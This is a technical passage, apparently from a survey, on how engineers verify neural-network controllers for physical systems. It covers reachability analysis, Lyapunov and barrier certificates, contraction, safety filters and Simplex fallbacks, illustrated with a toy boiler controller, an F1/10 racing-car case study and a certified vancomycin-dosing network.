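The benchmarks are small by machine learning standards. In one, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 units must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. In another, a vehicle steered by a network with 500 units must reach a target within ten seconds, from a starting position that varies by only 0.05 in each direction. VerticalCAS, which issues climb or descend advisories to pilots, uses nine networks with 100 hidden units each. Covering a whole operational design domain may require many thousands of such analyses, as it may with local proofs about a network.

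The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes better results than the year before, with some tools up to ten times faster. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported further notable speed-ups for JuliaReach on some benchmarks. Outside the competition, Shen and Chou computed enclosures for systems with up to 72 dimensions. They ran many analyses in parallel on a graphics processor and penalised large reachable sets during training to make the controllers easier to analyse. Controllers not trained for easier analysis will probably remain harder to verify.

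### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a controller that fails verification may create new failures, and blocking the last command before a violation often comes too late. A car that is already too fast and too close to an obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does, so the repair has to change an earlier command.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches for this earlier command. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one fixed command in each. Reachability analysis is easier for these controllers because the program can look up the exact command instead of bounding it.

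ReachECO computes the reachable sets forward until one fails. It then tries other commands in that set and checks whether any of them keeps all resulting runs safe. If none does, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Repairs for different failures can conflict because each cell can have only one command. A solver therefore looks for a combination that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO changes only the affected cells and then verifies the controller again.

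| Benchmark | Controllers | Before repair | Cells changed | Time | Proof after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | Not verified | 8 to 13% on average | 2 to 19 seconds on average | Unlimited time |
| Docking2D | 3 | Two safe in all 1,000 test runs, one in 75.9% | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes | Until docked |
| Car2D | 1 | Safe in all 1,000 test runs | 39 | 42 seconds | Passed |

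For cruise control, the lower figures apply when ReachECO is given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and the higher ones when it must find them. The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. A comparison method that retrained the same kind of controller on its failures also obtained proofs, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent of the behaviour.

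In the Docking2D benchmark, a craft has to approach a docking point slowly enough. Kresse and colleagues point out that no tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP could prove the original network safe for the benchmark's whole starting region. They proved safety for a larger region, but with their own type of controller, which is easier to verify. One controller needed no repair, but it failed in 4.4 per cent of runs that started outside the region covered by the proof.

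The Car2D controller, which steers around two obstacles, passed 1,000 random runs but then failed verification at the third step. The simulated runs almost never reached some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contain rare failures or the reachable sets were too large. The 1,000 successful runs don't rule out rare failures, since the boiler controller with the spike is certainly unsafe and would still pass 1,000 random runs about 17 per cent of the time.

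All three benchmarks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name scaling the method to more variables as the main challenge. The proofs also depend on formulas for the motion between two commands. Kresse and colleagues derived these separately for each benchmark, initially with help from generative AI, and reviewed them themselves. An assessor would want an independent check, since an error in the formulas could invalidate a proof.

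### Verified cars that crashed

An analysis can enclose every state the model can reach and still miss what the real plant does. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, showed this clearly in an experiment with a small F1/10 racing car. A neural network steered the car along a hallway and around a right-angled corner at up to 2.4 metres per second, using only a laser scanner that measured distances to the walls.

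Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that each read 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. They then tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. Their tool, Verisig, split the starting range into pieces 0.1 to 0.5 centimetres wide. It verified ten of the networks and didn't finish for the other two. With 61 rays, it didn't finish for any network. Analysing the network took about a tenth of the computing time. Analysing the car and its scanner took the rest, partly because a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls.

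Each of the 12 networks then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the same hallway with none covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The cars crashed because some laser rays glanced off shiny surfaces and didn't return, so the scanner reported free space where there was a wall. The model assumed that every ray returned. For the rays that did, it predicted more than 90 per cent to within five centimetres. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, the simulated cars crashed in similar ways.

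One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the ordinary hallway. The proofs could still all be correct, because they applied to a hallway without reflections. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real surroundings resemble the model. Their results support this only weakly, because the two unverified networks did just as well as the verified ones in the covered hallway.

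The effort a proof needed was more informative than whether it succeeded. In the ordinary hallway, the seven networks that Verisig verified with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, while the three that needed smaller pieces were safe in 12 of 30. A network that reacts strongly to small changes is harder to enclose and probably also reacts more strongly to a missing ray. But the comparison includes only ten networks, and six of the seven easier ones were trained with the same algorithm.

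### Allowing for errors in the model

Engineers can include a limited error in the model itself. For the boiler, they add a disturbance w that can take any value up to a stated limit at every step:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

Without the spike, this gives 0.7x + w. As long as w stays within ±0.3, a deviation that starts within ±1 stays there, so the proof for unlimited time still holds. The same margin covers an error in the plant's growth factor. If the true factor is between 0.9 and 1.5 instead of exactly 1.2, and there is no other disturbance, the plant differs from the model by at most 0.3.

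The proof applies to the real plant only if w stays within its assumed limit. In conformance testing, engineers compare the model with recordings of the real plant. If the model predicts a deviation of 0.35 and they measure 0.38, the limit on w has to be at least 0.03. They raise it until the model's sets contain everything they have recorded. The 3/N rule applies to these recordings as it does to tests, and recordings from a hallway with no shiny surfaces provide no evidence about reflections.

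Large errors are also hard to include in the analysis, even when engineers know about them. A missing laser ray can change a reading from one metre to the scanner's maximum of five. There are 20,349 ways to lose five of 21 rays, and the analysis would have to allow for each of them at every step. Ivanov and colleagues couldn't train a network that coped with such faults, so even a better verification method could not have proved the system safe.

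When the controller's estimate of its own state contains errors, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can give tighter results than computing sets forwards in time. It assigns each state a value, the smallest safety margin that disturbances and errors can cause during the rest of the run. For the boiler, the margin is 1 − |x|. A run from 0.43 without disturbances has margins of 0.57, 0.70 and then −0.71, so the value of 0.43 is −0.71 or lower. A program computes the values on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the run, and every state with a positive value is safe.

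Sensor errors can make far more states dangerous. If the boiler's reading can be off by up to 0.01, the controller may read 0.301 at any true deviation between 0.291 and 0.311. The range of deviations from which the spike can push the water out of bounds in one step is then about 40 times as wide as it is without sensor error. Random simulation will rarely find these failures, because the error has to take almost exactly the right value at the right moment.

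Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found the same problem with a simulated rover that navigates in the dark. They simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random errors in the rover's estimate of its position and heading. These runs missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi method identified. The method also produced the estimation errors that led to a collision. This comparison used a conventional controller. For a network trained to imitate that controller, they first had to bound the network's commands with α,β-CROWN, which made the result more cautious.

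They also compared the Hamilton–Jacobi method with NNV 2.0, an established tool that moves sets through the network and the plant. For the same network-controlled rover, NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton–Jacobi set after half a second and 3.2 times as large after two and a half seconds, because of the wrapping effect. NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor. An assessor who had only NNV's result would have rejected many safe starting states.

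In another case, a network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and a simple formula steered the aircraft. Lin, Pinto and Bansal measured the network's errors on test images and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway if the errors remained within limits that covered 99.68 per cent of those images. With limits wide enough to cover 99.7 per cent, the aircraft could leave the runway. They then found other settings for the steering formula that were safe with the wider limits. The proof does not apply when an image causes a larger error, so the assessor still has to judge how often such errors occur and how long they last.

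The method also needs a grid over all the state variables. The runway example has three variables and about a million grid points. The rover's grid adds time as a fourth dimension and has 100 million points, so the method is practical only for systems with few variables. Values between grid points are approximations, so a strict proof also needs a bound on the approximation error.

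## Proving safety and stability for all time with certificates

The boiler loop without the spike is safe for unlimited time because every step from the range ±1 ends inside that range. A reachability tool finds such a range only if its computed sets stop growing. An engineer can also guess a function that assigns a number to every state, then prove one fact about how that number changes in a single step. If the fact holds throughout a region that no run leaves, it holds at every step of every run in that region, so the engineer doesn't have to follow the runs. Control engineers call such a function a certificate.

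### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V resembles a measure of energy that runs down as the plant approaches its target. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, give these conditions for a loop that moves in steps and has its target at 0:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) for every x in S

S is a set of states that no run leaves, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. V shrinks by at least the same factor at every step, so it tends to zero and the plant tends to its target.

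For the boiler, V = x² is a natural guess. Without the spike, x⁺ = 0.7x, so V falls to 0.49V at each step. After 13 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to less than 0.01. This also proves that a run starting between −1 and 1 stays in that range, because V can't rise above its starting value.

With the spike, V rises from 0.09 to 2.93 in one step from x = 0.301. A verifier can find this because V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) is a single function built from the network, the plant equation and V, so the verifier can apply branch-and-bound to it as it does to the network's output. The verifier returns 0.301 or a nearby point as a counterexample. V fails to fall on an interval about 0.00094 wide, four times as wide as the one where the command exceeds 1. Random testing would therefore need about 6,400 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, instead of 25,700.

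Verifiers usually accept only boxes as input regions, while S is often an ellipse or a more irregular shape. Li and colleagues therefore define S as the part of a box where V is below some level ρ. They use the verifier to check that every x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions: V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. States in the box but outside S satisfy the first condition, so they can't make the proof fail.

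The third condition is also hard to verify near the target, because both sides approach zero there and leave the verifier no margin. Engineers therefore allow a tiny tolerance or exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. If they exclude a neighbourhood, a suitable proof still shows that the water gets close to its target and stays close, which is normally enough for a boiler.

The same approach can handle disturbances. If x⁺ = 0.7x + w, then

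V(x⁺) ≤ 0.7 · V(x) + (10/3) · w²

As long as w stays within ±0.3, the last term is at most 0.3, and V can't rise above 1 if it starts at or below 1. The reachable sets gave the same limit on the disturbance.

### Barrier functions

Safety doesn't require the plant to reach its target, only to avoid the unsafe states. A barrier function B separates the two kinds of state:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state

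B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0

A run that starts where B is zero or negative can therefore never become unsafe. For the boiler, B = x² − 1 works without the spike, because B is at most −0.51 after any step from the safe range. With the spike, a step from x = 0.301 raises B from −0.91 to 1.93.

The last condition is weaker for plants and controllers that run in continuous time. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, require B to fall only at states where it equals zero, because a continuous run must pass through such a state before it becomes unsafe. Relying on this weaker condition would be dangerous for a controller that reads its sensor at intervals, because the state can jump over the boundary between readings. The spiked controller passes a check of the boundary, since it brings the deviation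 at x = 1 and x = −1 back to ±0.7, but its failing run jumps over the boundary from 0.301.

A loop can be safe without being stable. If the spike were half as high, no step from the safe range would leave it, and B would prove safety for all time. But at x ≈ 0.30056, the controller's command would keep the deviation constant. The water would stay too hot indefinitely, so no Lyapunov function could exist for the whole range.

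### Valid certificates for small regions

The spiked controller has a valid certificate for part of its range. V = x² falls at every step from states between −0.3005 and 0.3005, which make up 30 per cent of the range. A lopsided function, x² for negative x and (x/0.3005)² for positive x, extends the proof down to −1 and covers 65 per cent. In fact, 99.83 per cent of starting states are safe. A barrier function that covered them all would need narrow spikes above zero around 0.301, 0.43, 0.614 and 0.878.

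A poorly chosen candidate for a Lyapunov function can also fail when the loop is stable. Suppose a loop's two deviations, a and b, follow a⁺ = 2b and b⁺ = 0.1a. Both shrink to a fifth of their value every two steps. But a² + b² rises from 1 to 4 in the step from a = 0, b = 1, so a verifier would reject it as a Lyapunov function. The function a² + 10b² falls to at most 40 per cent of its value at every step, which proves stability.

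A rejected certificate is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe, unless the counterexample also leads to a real failure in simulation. Edwards and colleagues likewise say that nothing can be concluded when their whole search finds no certificate. Every safe system is known to have a barrier function of the form they use, but a small network may not be able to represent it, and training may not find it.

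### Propose, check and retrain

Counterexample-guided synthesis automates the search for a certificate. A learner trains a certificate, usually a small neural network, to satisfy the conditions at a finite set of sample states. A verifier then looks for any state in the region that violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. The learner can also train the controller in the same loop, since the conditions depend on both the controller and the certificate.

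Suppose the samples are the 1,001 grid points that missed the spike. The controller and V = x² satisfy the conditions at all of them, and the verifier returns 0.301 as a counterexample. Retraining on this one point might lower the command there and leave a peak on either side. Fossil 2.0, a tool by Edwards and colleagues, therefore adds a cloud of random points around each counterexample. It also follows the gradient to where the violation is worst and adds those points. After retraining, the verifier has to check the whole region again.

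The tool rounds the certificate's coefficients before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function that the engineer receives. One of its two solvers, dReal, can return a counterexample that comes close to violating a condition but doesn't violate it. This may keep the loop running when the certificate is already valid, but it can't lead to a false proof.

Edwards and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks ten times with different random starting weights. The table shows a selection, with the average time of the successful runs.

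| Property | State variables | Controller | Neurons in certificate | Time (s) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | Part of the model | 6 | 0.16 | 10 |
| Convergence from a given set | 3 | Linear | 8 | 39 | 10 |
| Safety | 3 | Nonlinear, neural | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Safety | 8 | Part of the model | 10 | 52 | 7 |
| Reaching a target set safely and remaining near it | 2 | Linear | 24 | 27 | 10 |

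The tool had its lowest success rate, five runs out of ten, on a plant with only two state variables, whose starting states formed separate regions. The results provide little evidence about learned controllers, because almost all the controllers the tool trained were linear. The solvers also scale poorly as the number of state variables grows, and Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing them with verifiers designed for neural networks.

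Li and colleagues describe how to use such a verifier during training as well. α,β-CROWN computes an upper bound on the violation over a whole box of states, and this bound changes smoothly enough with the weights for training to reduce it directly. The program splits any box where the bound stays too high. The spike would raise the bound on every box that contained it, so training would push the spike down even if no sample landed on it.

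Counterexample-guided training, by contrast, often needs carefully chosen starting weights and can produce networks that are hard to verify. In the one comparison the tutorial reports, for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, training against the bounds gave a model five times faster to verify. Networks for this kind of task are small, with only 275 parameters in the verification competition's quadrotor problems.

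### Bounding the network with quadratic constraints

Older methods from control theory avoid splitting the network into cases. They replace it with a simple bound and prove that every controller within the bound is stable. A sector bound, for example, might state that the boiler's command always lies between −0.3x and −0.7x. This is the same as

(u + 0.3x)(u + 0.7x) ≤ 0

because one factor is positive and the other negative when u is between the two lines. With V = x², the change in V over one step is

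(1.2x + u)² − x² = 2.4(u + 0.3x)(u + 0.7x) − 0.064x² − 1.4u²

The first term on the right can't be positive, and the sum of the other two is negative unless x and u are both zero. V therefore falls at every step, however many units the network has. The proof requires finding the multiplier, here 2.4, and, when there are several state variables, the coefficients of V as well. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, can search for all of them at once.

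The spiked controller commands 4.48x at the tip, far outside the sector. A spike only 0.05 high would stay within the sector, so the proof would still apply. However, establishing such a sector requires analysing the network first.

Engineers can avoid this analysis by applying a sector bound to each unit, since a ReLU's output always lies between 0 and its input. The optimisation then has a multiplier for every unit, but the description is less precise. To the right of the low spike, the three units' contributions cancel exactly. The separate bounds would allow the first and third units to be fully on while the second is off, giving a command of about 139 at x = 1. No proof is possible with bounds this loose. Constraints that relate one unit to another can tighten them, but they make the optimisation program larger.

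Integral quadratic constraints extend the idea to parts of the loop that have memory. They limit a sum over the whole run instead of each moment. For example, a valve that responds one step late can have a large output when the current command is zero, so no sector bound holds. But if the valve starts at rest, the sum of its squared outputs over a run never exceeds the sum of the squared commands. An engineer can include this inequality in the proof without modelling the valve in detail.

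Li and colleagues note that semidefinite programs and related methods scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. Sum-of-squares methods, which prove that a polynomial can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares, also require polynomial equations for the plant. Edwards and colleagues warn that the numerical solvers are sensitive to rounding and can return invalid certificates. Recalculating the result exactly solves this problem. For the boiler, anyone can check the equation above by multiplying it out.

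### Contraction

Contraction analysis compares two runs with each other rather than with a fixed target. A loop is contracting if the distance between any two runs shrinks at a guaranteed rate. This is useful when the target moves, because a plant that starts slightly off its planned path will then converge to it.

Without the spike, the distance between two boiler runs shrinks by 30 per cent at each step. On the rising side of the spike, the loop multiplies small differences by about 3,000. Contraction limits how steeply the response can change, so it is a much stricter requirement than safety. The table shows how high a spike of the same width could be before each proof failed for the whole range.

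| What the proof shows | Highest spike allowed |
|---|---|
| The water never leaves the safe range (B = x² − 1) | 0.79 |
| The water returns to its target (V = x²) | 0.09 |
| Any two runs approach each other at every step | 0.00015 |

A bump of 0.001 would be harmless in practice but would break the contraction proof, at least when distance is measured in the ordinary way. More general methods let the measure of distance vary from state to state, and a second network can learn this measure.

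In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and such a measure together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. As in Li and colleagues' method, training reduced a bound over whole regions. It started with a region 1 per cent as wide as the final one in every direction and expanded it step by step. The final region allowed roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees and positions between −10 and 10 along each axis. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

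Two mathematical choices made this possible. The contraction condition concerns a 10 × 10 matrix whose entries are known only to within intervals. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, but an older theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Harapanahalli and colleagues also rewrote the condition so that interval arithmetic loses less information. In a one-dimensional example, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 1.5, while an algebraically equivalent formula gives 0, which is just low enough to prove contraction.

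The proof guarantees that two runs are closer together than at the start only after about 20 seconds, and it does not rule out their moving apart at first. The certified rate is 0.1, so the learned distance between the runs halves about every seven seconds, but this distance can be anywhere from 1 to about 7 times the ordinary distance.

The proof also doesn't show that the quadrotor stays in the certified region. In some of the 100 simulated runs from random starts, it left the region, then came back and followed the planned path. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave proving that it stays inside to future work, along with handling the command limits a real motor would impose. Until a proof covers both, the result is good evidence that training can produce certified networks for systems with ten state variables, but not a safety proof for the quadrotor.

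### From a safe envelope to a network

An engineer can also split the proof so that the verifier never has to consider time. A control envelope defines the commands permitted in each state. The engineer first proves that any controller staying within the envelope is safe forever, and a verifier then checks that the network stays within it.

The boiler's envelope follows directly from the barrier function. The next deviation, 1.2x + u, has to lie between −1 and 1, so the permitted commands are

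−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x

This requirement rules out exactly the commands that would take the water out of the safe range, which u ≤ 1 does not do. At x = 0.301 the highest permitted command is 0.639, so the spiked controller fails the requirement.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope that engineers have proved safe in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with physical motion. It then derives a requirement for the network, and any network that meets this requirement is also proved safe for unlimited time. Its developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

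### A certified drug-dosing controller

Vancomycert applies the same division to a learned controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and sets the next dose. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, or about 9,100 parameters. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated data from 50 patients whose doses followed a fixed rule.

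The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the controller gives. The plant model treats the body as a single volume V_d that absorbs the drug at rate k_a and eliminates it at rate k_e. A dose D then adds this concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V_d · (k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

The concentration from one dose rises to a single peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the concentrations from all doses. This sum is exact in the model used by Sirman and colleagues, because elimination is proportional to concentration, although they call it an overestimate. It therefore adds no extra safety margin to the proof.

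The key step is to find a requirement for a single dose that guarantees safety for all doses. If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose, then c plus the new dose's peak concentration must not exceed C_safe. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the requirement is linear and a network verifier can check it. For example, if k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour, V_d is 50 litres and C_safe is 20 mg per litre, the peak is 0.774 · D/V_d, and a patient at 12 mg per litre can receive at most about 517 mg.

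The proof for unlimited time proceeds by induction over the doses:

1. When the controller chooses a dose, the concentration c is at most C_safe.
2. Every earlier dose has passed its peak, because the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. The earlier doses' contribution can only fall from c.
3. The new dose adds at most C_safe − c, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the argument starts again.

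Sirman and colleagues wrote the network requirement in Vehicle, a specification language. Vehicle passes it to the verifier Marabou, which checks it for every concentration up to the limit and for stated ranges of the other inputs, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Vehicle also exports the requirement to Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of the induction. The Rocq proof covers any values of k_a, k_e and V_d that meet its assumptions, but Marabou must check the network again for a patient with different values.

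Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a proof that it could check, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the whole argument. Because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities, the verified network may also still request a tiny positive dose when the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit. The proof counts this dose as zero, and the pump would have to do the same.

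The theorem itself also has a gap. It adds up only the doses that the controller has given and leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none, and the gap looks repairable for others, since a real measurement would include the old drug and its concentration would normally only fall.

The proof doesn't show that the treatment works. A network that gave almost no vancomycin to anyone would satisfy the safety property, even though too little of the drug can let the infection continue. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network doses patients, because they wanted to demonstrate the method.

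Most importantly, the proof depends on the plant model being accurate. The model assumes an oral dose, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model's constants may also change during treatment, especially if the drug damages the kidneys that eliminate it. In the example above, if k_e fell to a fifth of its assumed value, the permitted dose of 517 mg would raise the concentration to about 20.7 mg per litre, which is above the limit, even though every step of the proof was correct.

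## Limiting the controller so that less has to be proved

The proof for the vancomycin network applies to one set of weights, so Sirman and colleagues would have to verify the network again after any retraining. Engineers can avoid this by designing the control loop to stay safe whatever the network outputs. The assessor then examines the parts that enforce the limits, which are usually much simpler than the network.

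### A learned correction of bounded size

In the boiler, an ordinary formula can supply the baseline command −0.5x while a network adds a correction v. A limiter first cuts v off at ±c. The next deviation is then

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5x + v = 0.7x + v

If x is between −1 and 1, the next deviation is at most 0.7 + c in size. The loop therefore stays safe for all time with any network if c ≤ 0.3, which is the same limit as for a disturbance.

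Suppose the network's correction is exactly the spike, 1.5 high. At x = 0.301 the limiter reduces it to 0.3, and the next deviation is 0.51 instead of 1.71.

The assessor still has to check the baseline, the plant equation and the limiter. The limiter is only a few lines of code, but it needs a defined response if the network's output isn't a valid number. The margin of 0.3 also has to cover every other source of error as well as the network, so if disturbances can shift the water by 0.1 per step, c can be at most 0.2.

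Schöning and colleagues propose this design and argue that engineers can test it for functional safety because they know the network's maximum influence. This argument holds in the boiler example only because the limit comes from the baseline's safety margin. With c = 0.4, a correction at x = 1 could raise the deviation to 1.1. Schöning and colleagues don't explain how to choose the limit.

A safe limit doesn't guarantee good control. A network that always added 0.3 would drive the water towards a deviation of 1 and hold it there. Lowering the limit to c = 0.1 reduces the largest lasting deviation to about 0.33, but gives the network less room to improve on the baseline. A fixed limit is also stricter than necessary in most states. For example, a correction of 1 would be safe at x = 0.

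### A fallback controller and a switch

The Simplex architecture gives the learned controller full control until a monitor switches to a simpler fallback controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation. The fallback must keep the plant safe or make it safe again, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires safety guarantees for the fallback and the switching mechanism, but not for the learned controller.

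Schöning and colleagues consider the fallback path trivial in theory but the setting of the switch non-trivial. Suppose the boiler's fallback, −0.5x, takes over whenever the deviation is larger than 0.8. The spike acts at a deviation of 0.301, which is too small to trigger the switch, and one step later the deviation is 1.71.

No useful threshold on x alone can prevent such a jump if the network's command is unlimited. If the hardware limits the command to ±0.5, a deviation of 0.41 can grow to at most 1.2 × 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.992 in one step, so 0.41 is a safe threshold. But the network then controls only the middle 41 per cent of the range.

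A better switch also checks the proposed command. It calculates 1.2x + u and hands control to the fallback if the result is outside ±1. From a deviation of 0.301, the fallback then brings the system to 0.21, and the network keeps control wherever its command is safe. For more complicated plants, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests basing the switch on a reachability analysis fast enough to run during operation.

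The network's freedom also depends on the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the plant back to its target. If engineers can certify only a small part of this region, the monitor has to switch to the fallback more often than necessary. To address this for mobile robots, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that switches between several fallback controllers and constructs the safe region during operation. The design maintained safety in tests with injected faults. Neural Simplex, an earlier variant described in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), reduces unnecessary fallbacks by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one.

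### Safety filters

Hess and colleagues call a mechanism a "safety filter" if it keeps the state in a provably safe set even when the learned controller would not. A switch is the simplest kind. Other filters change the command only as much as necessary. For the boiler at x = 0.301, the highest safe command is 0.639, so such a filter lowers the spike's command to that value.

| Design | Command at x = 0.301 | Next deviation |
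|---|---|---|
| Spiked controller alone | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| Correction limited to ±0.3 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Switch that checks the proposed command | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Filter with the smallest possible change | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The filter that changes the network's output least also lets the water reach the edge of the safe range, so a real filter would need a margin for disturbances.

Hess and colleagues compare three filters in a simple simulation of a car heading for an obstacle. The car starts 8 m away at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A stand-in for the learned controller never brakes. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it is safe as long as the remaining distance d is at least v²/10.

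A switching filter does nothing until d equals the stopping distance, which is 3.6 m at this speed. It then brakes as hard as possible, and the car stops right at the obstacle.

A barrier-function filter uses the spare distance

h = d − v²/10

as its barrier function. Here the safe states are those where h is zero or positive. The filter limits how quickly h may shrink, in this example to a rate of 2h per second. This is equivalent to limiting the acceleration a to

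a ≤ 10h/v − 5

At the start, h is 4.4 m and the limit is 2.3 m/s², so the filter lets the car continue without braking. The limit reaches zero when h is 3 m and the car is 6.6 m from the obstacle, and the filter begins to brake gently. The braking builds up to about 4 m/s² and then eases off. The ride is smoother than with the switch, but the filter intervenes 3 m earlier.

A predictive filter plans ahead instead of using a formula for the safe set. Every 0.05 seconds, it looks for a sequence of 30 commands that brings the car to a stop before the obstacle. If the learned controller's command can be the first in such a sequence, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it chooses the closest command that can. In the example, the car behaves much as it does with the switching filter, although the engineers only had to specify that the plan must end with the car no longer moving forward.

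For this car, the stopping distance gives the largest safe set exactly. For more complicated plants with few state variables, engineers can compute that set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and use it in a switching filter, which then intervenes as little as possible. Barrier functions are quick to use at runtime, but there is no general method for finding one, and those designed by hand are usually too cautious. Engineers can train a network as the barrier function, but *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a filter based on an unverified certificate does not guarantee correctness.

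### What a filter changes in the risk calculation

In Hess and colleagues' risk formula, a filter mainly lowers P(C|E), the probability that a critical event stays uncontrolled. The learned controller may propose dangerous commands as often as before, but the filter replaces them before they cause harm. If the model, the sensor readings and the safe set are all correct, P(C|E) falls to zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation and expect only a reduction in practice.

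Even a partial reduction could save much of the testing. Suppose an assessor knows that the filter fails to control at most one in 1,000 critical events, and that every such event would get out of control without it. The network can then behave hazardously 1,000 times as often at the same overall risk. Showing that its rate is low enough for SIL 3 would take 3.4 boiler-years without hazardous behaviour instead of 3,400.

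Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing for a different reason. One proof about a safe set might cover a whole class of similar scenarios, so testers would not have to run each one. But they present this as a requirement that researchers still have to substantiate, and they give no measurements. Certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller. Engineers still have to define the operational design domain and identify the hazards, because a filter can't protect against a hazard they left out.

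### Wrong models, wrong readings and no safe command

The car example assumes that the filter knows the car's position, speed and braking power exactly. If the position reading is wrong by 0.5 m, the switching filter may brake that much too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. If the road is wet and the brakes provide only 4 m/s², the car hits it at 2.7 m/s.

Engineers can allow for both errors by assuming the worst case. If they assume braking of 4 m/s² and add half a metre, the filter starts braking 5 m from the obstacle instead of 3.6 m. The car then stops in time as long as neither error exceeds its assumed limit. However, the filter also intervenes earlier when the road is dry and the readings are accurate. Robust barrier functions use the same principle, requiring the safety condition to hold under the worst disturbance within a stated limit.

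A filter can also fail to find a safe command. The predictive filter in the example plans 1.5 seconds ahead, so it can stop the car only from speeds up to 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s it finds no valid plan, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. A longer plan would solve this but take more computing. Hess and colleagues list worst-case computing time and solver reliability as challenges for predictive filters. If the solver fails at one step, the car can continue with the previous plan, which already ends in a stop. This is safe only if the model was accurate and the obstacle hasn't moved closer.

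Switching filters have another practical problem called chattering. The fallback moves the plant away from the edge of the safe set, the learned controller drives it back, and the filter switches again, possibly many times a second. Engineers can keep the fallback active for longer each time, but then the learned controller runs less of the time. Barrier-function filters largely avoid the problem because they intervene gradually.

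### A motor controller that learned on the test bench

In the Paderborn University doctoral dissertation *Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives*, Schenke (2026) used a safeguard of this kind on a real electric motor. A network learned by trial and error to make the motor produce the requested torque. Training on the motor itself captures effects that a simulation would leave out, but an untrained network could easily overload the motor.

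The motor's rated current was 13 A, and an emergency shutdown would stop it above 16 A. At every control step, the safeguard did the following:

1. It updated a simple linear model of the motor from the latest measurements.
2. It predicted the current that the network's command would produce.
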